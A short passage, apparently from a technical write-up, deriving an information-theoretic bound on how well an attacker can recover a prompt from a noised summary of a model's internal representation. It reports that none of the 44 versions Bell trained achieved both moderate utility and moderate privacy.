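(r/2) log₂(1 + average variance of the summary / variance of the noise) bits.

With 16 numbers and noise as strong as the signal, this bound is 8 bits. If the prompt is one of 2⁹⁶ equally likely texts (32 tokens at 3 bits each), an attacker must fail to recover the exact prompt at least 90% of the time. The bound depends on the length of the summary, not the width of the model, so in theory a short summary can avoid the problem with adding noise in thousands of dimensions. In practice, none of the 44 versions that Bell trained achieved both moderate utility and moderate privacy.
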